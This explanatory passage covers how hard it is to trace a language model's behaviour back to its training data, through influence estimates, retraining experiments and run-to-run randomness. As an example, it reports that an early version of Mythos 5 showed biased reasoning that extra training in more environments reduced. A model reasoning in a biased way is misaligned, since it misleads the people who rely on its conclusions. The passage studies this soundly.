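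The estimate can be poor if removing the example would change the weights in a way the approximation doesn't capture. It can also miss redundant causes. If thousands of documents teach the same habit, removing any one may have almost no effect, even though removing them all would eliminate the habit.

Retraining tests such a group directly, but repeating the full training of a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often use a smaller model or continue from a partly trained one. For example, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos 5 extra training in a wider range of environments, and its biased reasoning decreased. This is good evidence that such training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show which of the original training data caused the bias.

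Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data can turn out differently. Anthropic's simulated runs measure how much a model's behaviour varies between runs, but not how much the results of training vary. To measure that, the company would have to repeat the training several times with and without the extra environments. Even then, it would learn only the average effect of the environments. Because of the two-model problem, it still could not determine how this particular model would have turned out with different training.
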